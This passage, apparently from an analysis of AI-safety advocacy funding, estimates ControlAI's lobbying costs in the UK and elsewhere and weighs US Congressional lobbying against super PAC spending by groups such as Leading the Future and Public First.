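Staff would cost more too. Many employees have accepted lower pay because they care about the cause, and Miotti and colleagues expect to find fewer such people as ControlAI grows. It would employ about six people to run its advertising with $50 million, at salaries of $100,000 to $200,000, and about 20 with $500 million, at $200,000 to $400,000.

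The plan for Congress also assumes faster work than ControlAI has managed so far. According to the post, 18 advocates could in principle meet all 535 members within three to six months. At the post's reported rate of one person meeting 18 members in five months, they would need about eight months. At the slower rate lgonza reports, they would need about 18 months. They could reach every member's office much sooner, but they would often meet aides instead of members.

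The slowdown in recruitment may already have raised the cost per signature in London. Three staff at £100,000 a year each cost £75,000 for three months of work, from the end of January to early May 2026, and brought in at most 15 new names. That is £5,000 per signature, compared with an average of £3,200. The team was also working on the shutdown amendment in those months, so this may overstate the increase.

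Some costs could fall in new countries because new employees would inherit tested briefing materials, and a German or Canadian politician may take AI safety more seriously after hearing that more than 100 British colleagues have signed. ControlAI got its Canadian meetings with one employee who had no previous policy experience. Opening a small office in a new country may therefore be better value than hiring a tenth lobbyist in London.

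Opposition could raise the cost of advocacy more than salaries could. Miotti and colleagues argue that campaigns on subjects such as abortion are expensive because two large groups want opposite things, whereas almost nobody wants to die. But people who all want to avoid extinction can still disagree about how likely it is, or whether a rival country would respect a ban. Miotti and colleagues themselves expect a ban to mean giving up economic and military advantages. AI companies could tolerate a campaign with three lobbyists but might spend heavily against one with $50 million. More awareness could also backfire if a government concluded that superintelligence was so powerful that it had to be the first to build it.

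ControlAI's record is a good argument for modest growth, with a fixed sum for a few more countries and a check on whether politicians there do more than sign. It is not a sound basis for estimating the cost of a global treaty from the British cost per signature.

### What American law can do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI could leave the European market, but they would find it hard to escape American law because their headquarters are in the United States. Congress could require them to let government experts test a model before anyone uses it, even inside the company. The AI Act has a large gap in its coverage of such internal use. Congress could also limit exports of advanced chips, which would affect developers in other countries.

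The US government can also undo what advocates win elsewhere. It has threatened tariffs over European digital rules and ordered its lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The federal law that Leading the Future wants could override the Californian and New York rules on frontier models. A strong clause in the Code of Practice would be little help if the US government persuaded the EU not to enforce it. If an effective federal law would reduce risk 50 times as much as a further improvement to EU rules, an American election campaign could cost 50 times as much as a campaign in Brussels and be equally good value, provided each raised its chance of success by the same amount.

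Supporters of electoral spending can point to the crypto industry. According to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, the super PAC Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, and a major bill followed. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, in July 2025, but President Trump wanted that law too. Crypto money also helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, but he won in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million against him.

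Supporters of AI regulation also face a harder task than the industry if they want a federal law. A bill has to pass both houses, usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and can then be vetoed by the president. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman cited the 60-vote requirement as a reason for his opponents to seek a broader coalition. The same requirement would hinder a bill to override state AI laws, since 41 senators could normally block it. Electing a few reliable senators could therefore protect the state laws, even if it didn't produce a federal one.

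Opponents of such a bill have already won once without a super PAC of their own. In July 2025, before Leading the Future or Public First existed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after state officials, child-safety campaigners and other groups lobbied against the ban. This suggests that ordinary lobbying can sometimes defend state laws for much less than electoral spending would cost, though the industry has since become better organised.

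Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and some members of Congress may give in to its demands if they expect no one to defend them. That is the best argument for keeping a safety-aligned super PAC even if it seldom changes who wins. Until 2028, donors can lobby the newly elected Congress, where Wiener, Rutinel and eight other candidates supported by Public First will have seats.
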